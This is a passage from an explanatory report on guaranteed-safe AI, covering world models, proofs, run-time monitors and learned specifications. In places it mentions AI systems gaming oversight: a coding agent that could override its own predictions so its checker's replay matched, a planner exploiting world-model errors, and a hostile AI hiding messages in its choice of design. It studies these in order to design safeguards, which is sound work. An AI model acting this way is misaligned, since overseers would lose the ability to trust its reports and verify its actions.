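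### What does an explicit model add to a capable agent?

In the game experiments, a language model wrote the rules and a separate search program played the games. Newer coding agents can play by themselves, writing and running any code as they go. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether such an agent does better if it also has to maintain an explicit world model.

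The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules, what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100 means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

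Rodionov built four versions of an agent based on OpenAI's Codex. All of them had files, a command line and Python, and they differed only in their instructions and starting files:

- The *textual* version had to keep a written description of how it thought the game worked. It could still write throwaway scripts.
- The *executable* version also had to maintain a world model and a planner as working code, in any form it liked.
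- The *simplification* version had the same task, but between turns it received prompts to drop needless distinctions and replace special cases with general rules.
- The *exact replay* version also had to give its code a fixed structure and run a checker after each change. The checker replayed every recorded attempt and compared the predicted image with the real one, cell by cell, on a 64 × 64 grid.

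Each version played 25 public games once with each of two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. The textual row below gives scores, and the other rows give the points that each addition gained or lost. The last column compares each version's token use, weighted by price, with that of the version in the row above.

| | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high | Token use |
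|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 34.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 | 72.5 | – |
| + executable model | −0.6 | +4.1 | −7.7 | −2.8 | 18% less to 9% more |
| + simplification | −2.9 | +8.4 | +7.2 | +3.4 | 1.7 to 2.6 times as much |
| + exact replay | +8.6 | +0.6 | +7.3 | +1.7 | 1.2 to 1.5 times as much |

The agent scored lower in three of the four settings when it had to maintain executable code. It used about as many tokens either way, so it may have spent effort on its simulator that it would otherwise have spent on the game. The textual agent could write a quick script whenever it needed one, without having to keep a complete simulator working.

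Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might hurt an agent that didn't yet understand the game. For stronger agents, looking for general rules seems to have been worthwhile, although it roughly doubled the number of tokens. In the grid game, simplifying would favour "there is an edge" over a growing list of blocked squares.

Exact replay scored highest in all four settings, sometimes by very little. It scored 2 to 13 points higher than the textual version and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens. Some of the gain in the last step may come from the templates and other helper programs that this version also included, rather than from the replay itself. Rodionov didn't test exact replay without simplification.

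Luck also makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. In one game, with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the exact replay version got stuck on a wrong idea and scored under 5, while the simplification version scored 100. That one playthrough lowered the exact replay version's 25-game average by nearly 4 points relative to the simplification version's, which is more than several of the differences in the table.

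A better model and more reasoning effort had a larger and more consistent effect. Averaged over the four versions, scores rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest, and every version improved with each step up. As the bitter lesson would predict, the form of the world model mattered less than the general ability of the system writing it.

Rodionov then ran the textual and exact replay versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, exact replay scored 99.0 and completed all 183 levels, while the textual version scored 92.3 and left five unfinished. At maximum effort, both completed every level, with exact replay scoring 98.8 and the textual version 96.0. Exact replay took 7,758 actions and the textual version 10,111, compared with 17,135 in the human baseline. But exact replay used about three times as many tokens as the textual version. GPT-5.6 came out after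 these games had become public, so its training data may include material about them, and the scores may not carry over to new games.

The gap between the two versions shrank from 6.6 points to 2.8 when the model had more time to think. If it kept shrinking, developers who care only about performance would have less and less reason to build an explicit world model. The results are more encouraging for GS AI, because its verifier needs a world model whether or not the agent does, and the version with the most demanding explicit model had the highest score every time. That version needed more computation, but the price of computation keeps falling.

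However, the scores don't measure how accurate the world models were. The agent had instructions to run the checker, but nothing forced it to do so or to use its world model when choosing a move, so it could have played well with an inaccurate model. Even a perfect replay would cover only what had already happened, as in the grid game.

### Neural simulators and hybrids

A neural simulator is a black box, like the model inside MuZero, that learns from examples to predict what will happen next.

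*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for text environments, recommends writing the model as code when the rules are fixed and a program can express them. When the outcome depends on everyday knowledge or the behaviour of unfamiliar websites, it recommends having a language model predict the outcome directly. This takes a lot of training data. About 20,000 recordings were enough for simple household and science games, where single-step accuracy reached about 99%. For predicting the results of using software tools, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 recordings.

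In the robot tasks, LeWM did much better than VisualPatchWorld at pushing and also beat it at reaching, while VisualPatchWorld did better at navigation and moving the cube. But VisualPatchWorld received exact positions from the simulator, while LeWM had only images. When VisualPatchWorld had to get the current positions from images, its success rate with the cube fell from 86% to 66%, below LeWM's 74%, leaving it ahead only at navigation. It had still used exact recordings to learn how objects move.

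As of late 2026, code world models do better than neural simulators where people can write down the state and the rules are exact, as in board games. They can also stay accurate over long sequences, and they need little data. Neural simulators do better with images and physical contact, and they are often the only option when nobody knows how to describe the state.

Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Code World Model*, combine code with a trained video model. A coding agent keeps track of a game world, and the video model draws it. If a player assassinates a city's ruler and leaves, the code records the death and updates the city's factions, even though none of this is on screen. The code then produces a crude animation of where everything is, and the video model turns it into realistic pictures. The researchers trained the video model on five hours of gameplay from *Grand Theft Auto V*. They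 give examples that look right but do not measure how well the system predicts anything.

This division lets people inspect the consequences of an event, but it leaves some of the physics in the black box. For example, the code determines whether a sword hits, and the video model fills in the detailed motion. For a robot, the detailed motion at contact may determine whether somebody gets hurt.

The driving system in *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. A program calculates how the car would move if it followed a proposed plan, starting from its current speed and turning rate. A neural network predicts what would happen around the car, including the risk of a collision. The system scored 93.6 on a standard driving benchmark, compared with 91.7 for the next best in the comparison. Adding the program to two existing planners also improved them without retraining.

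Here too, people specified the program, using a known model of how vehicles move. They left pedestrians and other drivers to the network because they thought intentions can only be learned from data. Dalrymple and colleagues divide their example of a self-driving car similarly. But a guarantee would have to cover both the program and the network, and collisions depend on the network, which nobody can read.

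### A probability for every theory

In the grid game, both the edge and the obstacle explain the record, and the repair loop keeps whichever one the language model happened to write. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the GS AI paper, wants AI systems to keep many theories and give each a probability. The rule for doing this is Bayes' theorem:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) P(T) / P(D)

T is a theory and D is the data. P(T) is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, and it is usually higher for simpler theories. P(D | T) is the probability of seeing this data if the theory is true. Dividing by P(D) makes the probabilities of all the theories add up to 1.

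Suppose the edge explanation starts with a probability of 0.6 and the obstacle explanation with 0.4. Both predict the four recorded moves perfectly, so their probabilities don't change. The system would give moving right from (2, 1) a 40% chance of ending at (3, 1), where the pit might be. The repair loop's program would have ruled out that outcome.

Now suppose someone tries the move with a harmless copy of the game. A sensor that is right 90% of the time, and otherwise reports the other square, says that the counter went to (3, 1). The probability of the obstacle theory becomes

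(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

The calculation is easy with two theories, but a realistic problem has far too many to list. One of Bengio's proposals is the kind of neural approximation that the GS AI paper describes. A neural network would learn to generate explicit theories roughly in proportion to their probability, so a theory with a probability of 10% would come up about one time in ten.

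More computation should improve the approximation, but this isn't guaranteed. A network may never generate the true theory, and more training on the theories it does generate might not reveal that one is missing. The probabilities also come from a black box. People could read the edge theory and the obstacle theory, but they couldn't check by hand that 0.6 and 0.4 were the right probabilities if there were millions of theories.

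Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. The original proposal describes a design but reports no experiments, so it has no scores to compare with those above.

Some code-based systems already do something similar on a small scale. PoE-World combines many short programs, each describing one aspect of how the world behaves, and learns how much weight to give each one. In Bai's adaptation, it reached 84% with the cube but averaged 27% over the four robot tasks. But its weights aren't probabilities of complete theories, so these results are weak evidence about Bengio's approach.

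### Did anybody read the programs?

People did read some of the programs, mostly to find out why they had failed. One of WorldCoder's programs for the robot arm contains the line `finger.x += dx`, which moves the fingertip as if it floated freely, but a real fingertip can go only where the arm's joints allow. Anyone who knows this can see the mistake in that line, whereas from the 6% success rate they could tell only that something was wrong. Lehrach and colleagues also printed examples of their generated code, so outsiders can inspect them.

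Reading a program is even more useful when it does well. VisualPatchWorld reached its goal in 96% of navigation attempts in two rooms separated by a wall. According to Bai's analysis, its world model has no term for walls or doors, so routes planned using it go straight through walls. The planner probably still reached its goal because it checked its real position every few steps and planned again. Someone who knew only the score would think the model was almost perfect. A verifier couldn't check the real position along the way, so it could certify a route through a wall.

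It is less clear whether people could read all of a larger program. These studies mainly report accuracy, success rates and computation, not program length or how long a person needs to understand the code. A fitted template for one robot task is short because it contains little more than a known form of motion and a few constants. A program that must reproduce every cell of a 64 × 64 image is likely to be longer, and some of its code will handle drawing rather than how the game works.

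Rodionov published the world models that the agents wrote, but nobody had to approve them before the agents acted. The prompts for simplification didn't set a maximum length either. In the exact replay version, if the agent couldn't explain some detail of an image, it could override its own prediction to make the replay match, and the checker reported every override as a warning. A human auditor could start with those warnings, which mark where the program copies the record without explaining it.

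## How good must the world model be for the guarantee to hold?

The guarantee holds only if the world model includes everything that could lead to a breach of the safety specification. The model can be vague about almost everything else. Critics and defenders of GS AI disagree about whether this requirement is modest or enormous.

### Telling harmless code from an attack

In a 2024 forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic applied the idea to computer code. Suppose the specification requires only that a screen always shows which programs are running on a computer, and the AI submits a new program. The program might be harmless, or it might falsify the display by exploiting a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the defenders don't know about. The verifier has to reject every program unless the world model can distinguish the two cases, which requires predicting the effects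 of flaws that human experts have missed. The critic concluded that such a model would probably need nearly as much intelligence as the AI, and doubted that people could make one they could read.

Skalse, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the rest of the planet. Cryptographers can prove, given some assumptions, that a protocol is unbreakable without predicting how its users will behave. When the critic asked what use a readable model as smart as GPT-3 would be, Skalse answered that GPT-3's abilities were wide but shallow, while safety proofs mostly need a narrow but deep model.

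The critic then asked whether the safety variables depend on everything else. A program that predicts scientific papers only in lower-case letters is about as hard to build as one that predicts any text, even though its task sounds narrower. *Zero-days* raise the same worry. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could corrupt other programs' data by repeatedly reading its own memory, because electrical disturbance leaks between neighbouring cells on the chip. A proof that the program accesses only its own memory could have been valid without ruling this out.

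Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI expect the world model to leave out a lot, depending on the task. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* gives the example of a robot that does chemistry experiments. Its model must include the laws of chemistry to rule out explosions, but most other robots' models can ignore the microscopic level. This works if somebody correctly decides in advance which robots' models need chemistry, including less obvious cases such as a cleaning robot that could mix bleach with the wrong product.

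The exchange ended without an example that both sides accepted. The critic pointed out that people can already verify bridges and protocols with ordinary tools, and asked for something that could be checked only with a new world model. Skalse suggested a detailed model of the human body that could prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model, and the body is a hard case for Skalse because so many of its parts interact. Skalse also argued more generally that engineers already factor out a huge amount of complexity on a small scale, so it should be possible on a larger one.

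Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that if proofs that a drone can't crash were remotely practical, several would already exist, because they would be worth a great deal of money. This argument was stronger when proofs took years of expert labour. AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, so the lack of such proofs is no longer much evidence about whether the world model was the obstacle.

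### A range instead of a forecast

A model can allow for the rest of the world without predicting it. A *sound overapproximation* is a model that includes every possibility that can happen, and perhaps some that can't. For example, the flow of water into a town's tank may depend on the weather, the price of electricity and what thousands of people are doing, but it can't exceed what the pump and the pipe can carry. An engineer can work out that limit without forecasting any of those things.

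The tank with the slow valve (up 1 unit per second, down 2, with a two-second delay) shows what this costs. Suppose the level must stay between 1 and 12. If the level can rise by r per second and the delay can last d seconds, the controller has to signal "close" at a level C and "open" at a level O, such that

C + rd ≤ 12 and O − 2d ≥ 1

The original controller's levels, 10 and 5, just meet both conditions. Now replace the exact figures with ranges:

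| What the model allows | Highest safe level for "close" | Lowest safe level for "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of exactly 1, delay of exactly 2 seconds | 10 | 5 |
| Rise of up to 1.5, delay of exactly 2 seconds | 9 | 5 |
| Rise of up to 1.5, delay of up to 3 seconds | 7.5 | 7 |
| Rise of up to 2, delay of up to 3 seconds | 6 | 7 |

In the third row, the guarantee still holds, but on an ordinary day, with a rise of 1 and a delay of two seconds, the level moves only between 3 and 9.5. The tank therefore uses only 6.5 of the 11 usable units the owner paid for. In the fourth row, the controller would have to signal "close" before the level reached the point where it may signal "open", so no pair of switching levels is provably safe, even if the real tank would never have overflowed.

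So the range has to be wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. No theorem guarantees that such a range exists for a given system. Soundness is also a claim about the world, and somebody has to justify it. A model can work well without that justification. For example, Google DeepMind simulated the soft rubber of a table-tennis robot's bat with three extra springs, and the robot played well, but nobody had proved a limit on how far the springs could differ from real rubber.

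### Screening DNA

The same trade-off appears on a much larger scale in biology. DNA synthesis machines could in principle make a dangerous virus, and predicting exactly how ill a new virus would make somebody is hopeless. Some defenders of GS AI propose a cruder proof, that the virus can't enter human cells and therefore can't infect a person. A screening program would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, then model what happens in a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres to check whether any viral protein can bring about entry.

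This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to get into human cells to work. To allow some of them, the defenders suggest stockpiling antibodies against each threatening protein, and refusing to synthesise a sequence only if no antibody works against its protein. They accept that all this is beyond current abilities.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) criticises a related proposal, that DNA machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans, as wildly beyond the state of the art. Such a proof would take quantum chemistry and perhaps a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists can't identify about 40% of the RNA in the human body. The cruder screen avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require anyone to know what all that RNA does. But it still needs a reliable "no" for every pair of proteins, and it covers only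 infection, so a sequence that passed could code for a toxin or for a virus that kills wheat.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both the GS AI paper and the proposal that Hatfield-Dodds criticised, replied that the machine was never meant to judge what is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would establish that the machine can't make anything else. This is an extreme overapproximation, because it treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous. The world model then needs to describe only the machine and the ways somebody could tamper with it, which is a realistic engineering problem. But people still have to work out which sequences are safe, and scientists would have to wait for approval before making anything new.

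### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people by allowing every behaviour in a set, much as a model can allow every inflow up to a limit. But people can do many different things. Suppose a delivery robot needs one second and one metre to stop, and its specification is that it must never be moving when it touches someone. If the model caps people's approach speed at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, the robot has to stay 2.5 metres from everybody while it moves. If the cap is 5 metres per second, to allow for running, it has to stay 6 metres away. On a busy pavement, only a robot that never moves could meet that condition. The walking-speed cap makes the robot useful again, but the proof no longer applies once a child runs towards it.

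Dalrymple, posting as davidad, conceded that the approach is most likely to fail through this kind of paralysis, where the AI "does nothing". He thought some valuable tasks would avoid the problem, such as installing solar panels with a fleet of robots that do no harm to animals or lasting damage to buildings, and talk to people only from a strict script. The script is needed because nobody knows how to specify which influences on a person's mind are acceptable. In another discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, the critic Joe Collman asked for a specification that would let an AI radically change someone's ideas but not drive them insane. Dalrymple proposed ruling out nearly all mental influence until somebody solves that problem. A chatbot can't work under that rule, and GS AI's defenders generally don't propose it as a way to make chatbots safe.

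Crowds are easier to predict than individuals. If each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, the number of kettles in use will usually be within a couple of hundred of 10,000. A model of a power grid can use that total without predicting any one household. The calculation fails when people react to the same event, for example when a popular television programme ends and many viewers put the kettle on at once.

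Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a model meant to control a general AI can't avoid people in these ways. Such an AI could do social as well as physical harm, so the model would have to predict human society. Theories in physics usually predict well within a fairly clear range of conditions. Theories in economics or psychology have blurry limits, and many of them imply that people are unpredictable. Worden sees some hope in models that assign probabilities to many theories, as Bengio's would, but expects the wide spread of outcomes to make the controller block more actions, as the wider range of inflows did with the tank. Worden's argument is a serious problem for using GS AI on a general assistant, but it matters little for a pump or a solar-panel robot with a fixed script.

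### What an error-free record can guarantee

Sometimes nobody can derive a range from physical limits, and the main evidence for a model is that it has predicted well so far. Suppose that somebody replays 3,000 recorded steps, as in the tests of code world models, and every prediction matches. If the model were wrong on a fraction ε of steps, and the steps were independent, it would pass with probability

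(1 − ε)³⁰⁰⁰

A model with an error rate of 0.1% per step would pass the test about 5% of the time, and a model with a higher error rate would pass less often. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1% per step.

That sounds excellent, but errors accumulate over a long plan, as they do when a language model predicts step by step. The GS AI paper's lower bound on the chance of n correct steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is only about 37% for 1,000 steps. The table gives the bound for three error rates, along with the size of the error-free record that would establish each rate with 95% confidence:

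| Length of plan | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.01% | ε = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 steps | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 steps | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Error-free steps needed | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The 37% is a worst case, not a forecast. The model may be perfect, or most of its errors may have nothing to do with safety, but we can guarantee only what the evidence supports.

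The real guarantee may be even weaker, because recorded steps are rarely independent. If the 3,000 steps come from 30 recordings, and a model that gets one step of a recording right tends to get the rest right too, the evidence is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the error rate could be almost 10%.

The arithmetic also applies only to situations like those in the record, and an AI that searches for good plans may end up in different ones. Suppose it compares 10,000 possible actions and the model is wrong about the consequences of 0.1% of them, or ten actions. If one of those errors makes a bad action look like the best one, the AI will choose it. An engineer's calculations for a bridge don't have this problem, because no search is selecting for their errors.

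Skalse acknowledged this problem in an example about chess. Developers could train a network to predict the rules of chess, estimate how often it is wrong, and prove that a chess program can't lose within n moves according to that network. Usually, people instead play against the program and train it on its losses, which reveals only the weaknesses they happen to find. Skalse considers the proof much better evidence, but notes that the program might exploit errors in the network. An opponent could exploit them too, since a proof about every possible game must cover the games in which the network has the rules wrong.

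Testing alone is an impractical way to show that disasters will be rare enough. Dalrymple has given one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it would take 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, or one year with 3,000 independent copies. A guarantee that strong has to rest on something better tested than the model itself, such as laws of physics that scientists have checked in many other systems.

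### Shorter horizons and run-time monitoring

A shorter plan gets a better bound, so the GS AI paper suggests letting an AI operate for a limited time and then verifying it again. If the new verification fails, the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode.

Shorter plans help because each new plan starts from measurements of the real situation, so errors in earlier predictions don't carry over. Without those new measurements, a hundred plans of ten steps each give the same 37% as one plan of 1,000, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A monitor can also compare each prediction with what happened, and hand control to a simple backup at the first mismatch. An error then matters only if it does damage before the backup takes over. If at most one error in 100 does so, the bound on the chance of avoiding damage over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. But the "one in 100" is also a claim about the world,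 and it needs evidence.

One design for such systems is the *black-box simplex architecture*. The verifier proves only that the simple backup can still keep the system safe, not that the clever controller is safe. For the tank in the third row of the table, the backup can prevent an overflow as long as it signals "close" by level 7.5. If the check runs once per second, the level could rise by 1.5 before the next check, so the backup has to take over as soon as a check finds the level above 6. Below 6, a black-box AI can operate the valve in any way without risk of overflow. The verifier's predictions have to cover only the next second plus the time the backup needs.

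This requires a safe state that the system can reach in time. A tank has one, because its valve can close. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and nobody can take back a drug a patient has swallowed or a secret an AI has published. Monitoring also misses errors in things that nobody measures.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks run-time monitoring is an excellent idea, but objects that it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. The objection isn't quite right, because the guarantee applies only if the world model is correct, and the monitor checks whether it is. But it is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", since people who hear it are unlikely to expect a condition.

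### A model that answers by proof

After leaving ARIA's programme, Dalrymple said in Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* that the world model would be used to answer questions such as whether somebody can prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He said people commonly mistake it for a simulator, which would have to predict the weather in 15 years.

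It's difficult to predict the path of a marble in a bowl after many bounces. But conservation of energy is enough to prove that a marble starting at rest below the rim can't get out without extra energy, whatever path it takes. Dalrymple expects AIs to use energy arguments like this, as well as *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which proves that each part of a system behaves well as long as its neighbours do and then combines the results.

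People would write and audit only the assumptions behind these proofs. Dalrymple argues that these assumptions can be explicit because the best scientific theories are short, whereas the best engineering designs, such as computer chips, are incomprehensibly complicated. He expects the proofs to be incomprehensible too, and the assumptions to be "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole. Checking the assumptions might take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

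Neural networks could still do much of the computation in a proof if the proof limits their error, because checking a solution to an equation can be far easier than finding one. Suppose a tank drains according to x′ = −0.2√x from a level of 1, and a network proposes that the level is about 1 − 0.19t during the first second. The proposed level falls at a constant rate of 0.19, while the equation gives a rate of 0.2 at the starting level of 1 and 0.18 at the final proposed level of 0.81. The proposed rate is therefore never wrong by more than 0.01. Because a fuller tank drains faster, any error in the level tends to shrink, so the proposed level can't be wrong by more than 0.01 during that second. This check doesn't require solving the equation or examining the inside of the network. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly, and a bound like this soon becomes useless.

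This account answers the puzzle about code better than Skalse's did, because it separates what the model contains from how clever anyone has to be to reason about it. The rules a processor follows are explicit, even though nobody knows every flaw that results from them. The AI that wrote the program would also have to supply a proof that the program leaves the display alone. If the AI can't, the program doesn't run, and neither the model nor its human readers have to recognise an attack. The model can therefore be much less capable than the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strong player. But it still has to contain the relevant facts, including the electrical leakage between memory cells. A cleverer prover doesn't help where science hasn't yet found those facts, as in much of biology.

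Dalrymple also wants each task to have only one correct answer, and the AI to prove that it has found that answer. If many designs for a face mask met the specification, a hostile AI could hide a message in its choice among them. People would therefore add perhaps 50 tie-breaking criteria, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design remained. The AI could then only give that design or decline to answer.

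Dalrymple estimates that tasks for which people could write such specifications produce between 5% and 12% of GDP. He gave no calculation, so this is one well-informed person's guess. That is a lot of money, but he said it is far less than unrestricted AI could offer. He still believes the approach is technically feasible, though he no longer expects governments and companies to agree to use AI only in this way.

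### Conditions nobody engineered for

Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint about world models is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple would presumably reply that people have already tested the relevant science at scales far beyond anything that affects a power grid. This is convincing about the laws of physics, but accidents often come from details such as a corroded valve or a mislabelled cable, which those laws don't specify and somebody has to add to the model of each site.

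Hatfield-Dodds also considers it unrealistic to build sound overapproximations tight enough to prove non-trivial safety properties of advanced AI. This is too strong as a claim about every system, since aeroplane controllers already have proofs of this kind. Hatfield-Dodds's better point is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is important.

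High-reliability engineering suggests why success with the first kind of system may not carry over to the second. Engineers who build a bridge or a sensor know exactly what it has to do in every condition they care about, and they understand it well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they can't test. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may still crash at high speed in cold rain. Developers have a strong financial incentive to build AIs that could found companies and run them for years, often doing things nobody has thought of. Nobody could have written a complete specification for the founder of Amazon in 1994, because the cloud computing business that later became so valuable didn't exist yet.

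Run-time monitoring can detect the cold rain and stop the car. But a company run by AI would stop all the time if it had to stop whenever the world departed from its model, because much of a new company's value comes from finding what other people's models have missed. Defenders of GS AI accept that each guaranteed system will be narrow and hope to build many, starting with critical infrastructure. That could make power grids and water supplies much harder for a hostile AI to attack, but it would provide no guarantee about the AIs that run companies.

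## Can specifications be learned, and who can tell that they are right?

Machines can learn specifications, and language models now write short ones more reliably than the people who compiled one of the main benchmarks. It is harder to tell whether a specification is right, because a proof checker only compares a proof with the specification, and no formal method can compare the specification with what people meant. As Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization*, only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

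### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output y must be in order:

yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use this example in *claimcheck* to show that a verified program can be useless.

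A counterexample generator can expose the gap. It takes an input with a known right answer, damages the answer, and checks whether the specification still accepts it. For the input [3, 1, 1], the right answer is [1, 1, 3]. The table shows what three versions of the specification would do:

| Proposed output | In order | In order, with the same numbers, ignoring repeats | In order, and a rearrangement of the input |
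|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 3] | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| [ ] | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| [1, 3] | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| [1, 3, 1] | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The second version excludes the empty list but lets a program throw away repeated numbers. The third version fixes this, because each number in a rearrangement must occur as often as it did in the input.

A specification can also be too strict. With < in place of ≤, it would reject [1, 1, 3], and no program could sort the list. The generator therefore also has to check that the specification accepts right answers. (Researchers call the two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which.)

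A person or a program that people already trust has to supply the right answers, and can supply only finitely many. For a program that sorts people by age, the third version allows two people of the same age to appear in either order. The generator can't detect whether that is a flaw unless somebody supplies an example with a tie and the right order.

Experts make the same mistake in practice. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the items two lists share. It required every item in the result to be in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. An automated test found the gap, and it was fixed by also requiring the result to include every shared item.

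### Learning from what people do

An AI can watch people and infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much people want it. A verifier could then in principle prove that another AI respects those preferences. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data don't determine the reward function.

Suppose a driver takes a route that is ten minutes longer but lowers the chance of a crash by one in a million. If the driver cares only about time and safety, and a crash is as bad as losing w minutes, the choice shows that

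w × 0.000001 ≥ 10

so w is at least 10 million. It could be any larger number. Watching the driver make other choices may narrow the range.

Other ambiguities remain however long we watch. Give every place an arbitrary number Φ, and add Φ(end) − Φ(start) to the reward for each stretch of road. On a trip from A to B through C, this adds

Φ(C) − Φ(A) + Φ(B) − Φ(C) = Φ(B) − Φ(A)

The number for C cancels out, so every route from A to B gains the same amount and the driver's choice stays the same. These numbers therefore can't be learned from the driver's choice of route. But they affect which roads a safety rule such as "never use a stretch of road with a reward below −5" would forbid.

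The inference also depends on an assumption about how people choose. If the driver took the longer route out of habit, the estimate of w is meaningless. Dalrymple and colleagues report that many reward learning methods are highly sensitive to such assumptions.

The result can be explicit, as w is, but for realistic tasks it is usually a neural network that people can't read. A reward function also isn't automatically a safety specification. An AI that maximises a reward may always have reason to seek more, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to go further.

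### Learning from existing code

Software developers can extract rules from programs they already have. Daikon, a tool from 1999, runs a program many times and lists the properties that held in every run. Its results are explicit, but they describe what happened, which may not be what anybody wanted. If a similar tool monitored the water tank and the tank overflowed in one recorded run, "the tank never overflows" wouldn't be on the list.

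A language model can read the code along with a description of the task, so it may notice when the code is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests. Of these, 903 gave wrong answers. Three language models wrote specifications for all the programs without knowing which ones worked. A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is faulty.

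Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the faulty program passed verification. The model had copied the program's mistake into the specification in 111 of these cases and had written a specification too weak to exclude the mistake in the other 74. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode and couldn't classify many of the more complicated specifications, so "a quarter" probably understates what these models could do.

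The experiment also showed why developers shouldn't select specifications by whether they pass. On the correct programs, 23% of the specifications passed when the models were given only the code, compared with 18% when they were also given the description. One task was to count the cells in a diamond that grows by a ring of cells at each step. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, and verification succeeded immediately, as it would have even if the formula had been wrong. Given the description too, it wrote the rule for adding each ring, which is closer to the task as stated, but the automatic solvers failed to prove that the rule and the formula agree.

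### Translating English into logic

A language model can also translate a description in ordinary language into explicit logical conditions. Lahiri reports that conditions written this way caught one in eight of the bugs in a collection of hundreds of real ones from Java projects, including some that Daikon had missed.

The main difficulty is that English is ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appeared twice. Both readings are easy to formalise, but it is hard to know which one the user meant.

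TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, asks users what their code should do. It has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and shows the user a proposed output to approve or reject. Each answer eliminates some candidates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark tasks, but the method makes good use of people's time because they only review cases where their answer makes a difference.

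Amster and colleagues check a formal specification by translating it back into English. In their tool, claimcheck, one language model describes the specification without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first item of a list, but the specification removed the last. The description included the phrase "all elements except the last one", which made the mistake obvious. When the first model could see the request, the share of faulty specifications the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, probably because the model's descriptions tended to follow the request instead of the specification.

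Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. Many of the faulty pairs came from altering a correct one, so they also included 1,029 rewrites that kept the meaning, to stop models from scoring well just by spotting edits. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs passed verification.

The score was the average of the share of faithful statements that the checker accepted and the share of faulty ones that it caught. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 to 84% when it compared the request with the formal statement in a single step, and 88 to 93% with the two-step method. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91 to 95% in a single step, and a version of the two-step method added almost nothing once the single step had the same instructions. A better general model made the special technique nearly unnecessary, as the bitter lesson would predict.

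These scores are for single functions and theorems, and many of the faults were easy to find. In one of the languages, 92% of the faulty statements were the opposite of the right one. Long specifications would also need much higher accuracy, because the risk of missing a fault grows with the number of clauses, as a world model's errors build up over many steps.

### Networks for words like "harm"

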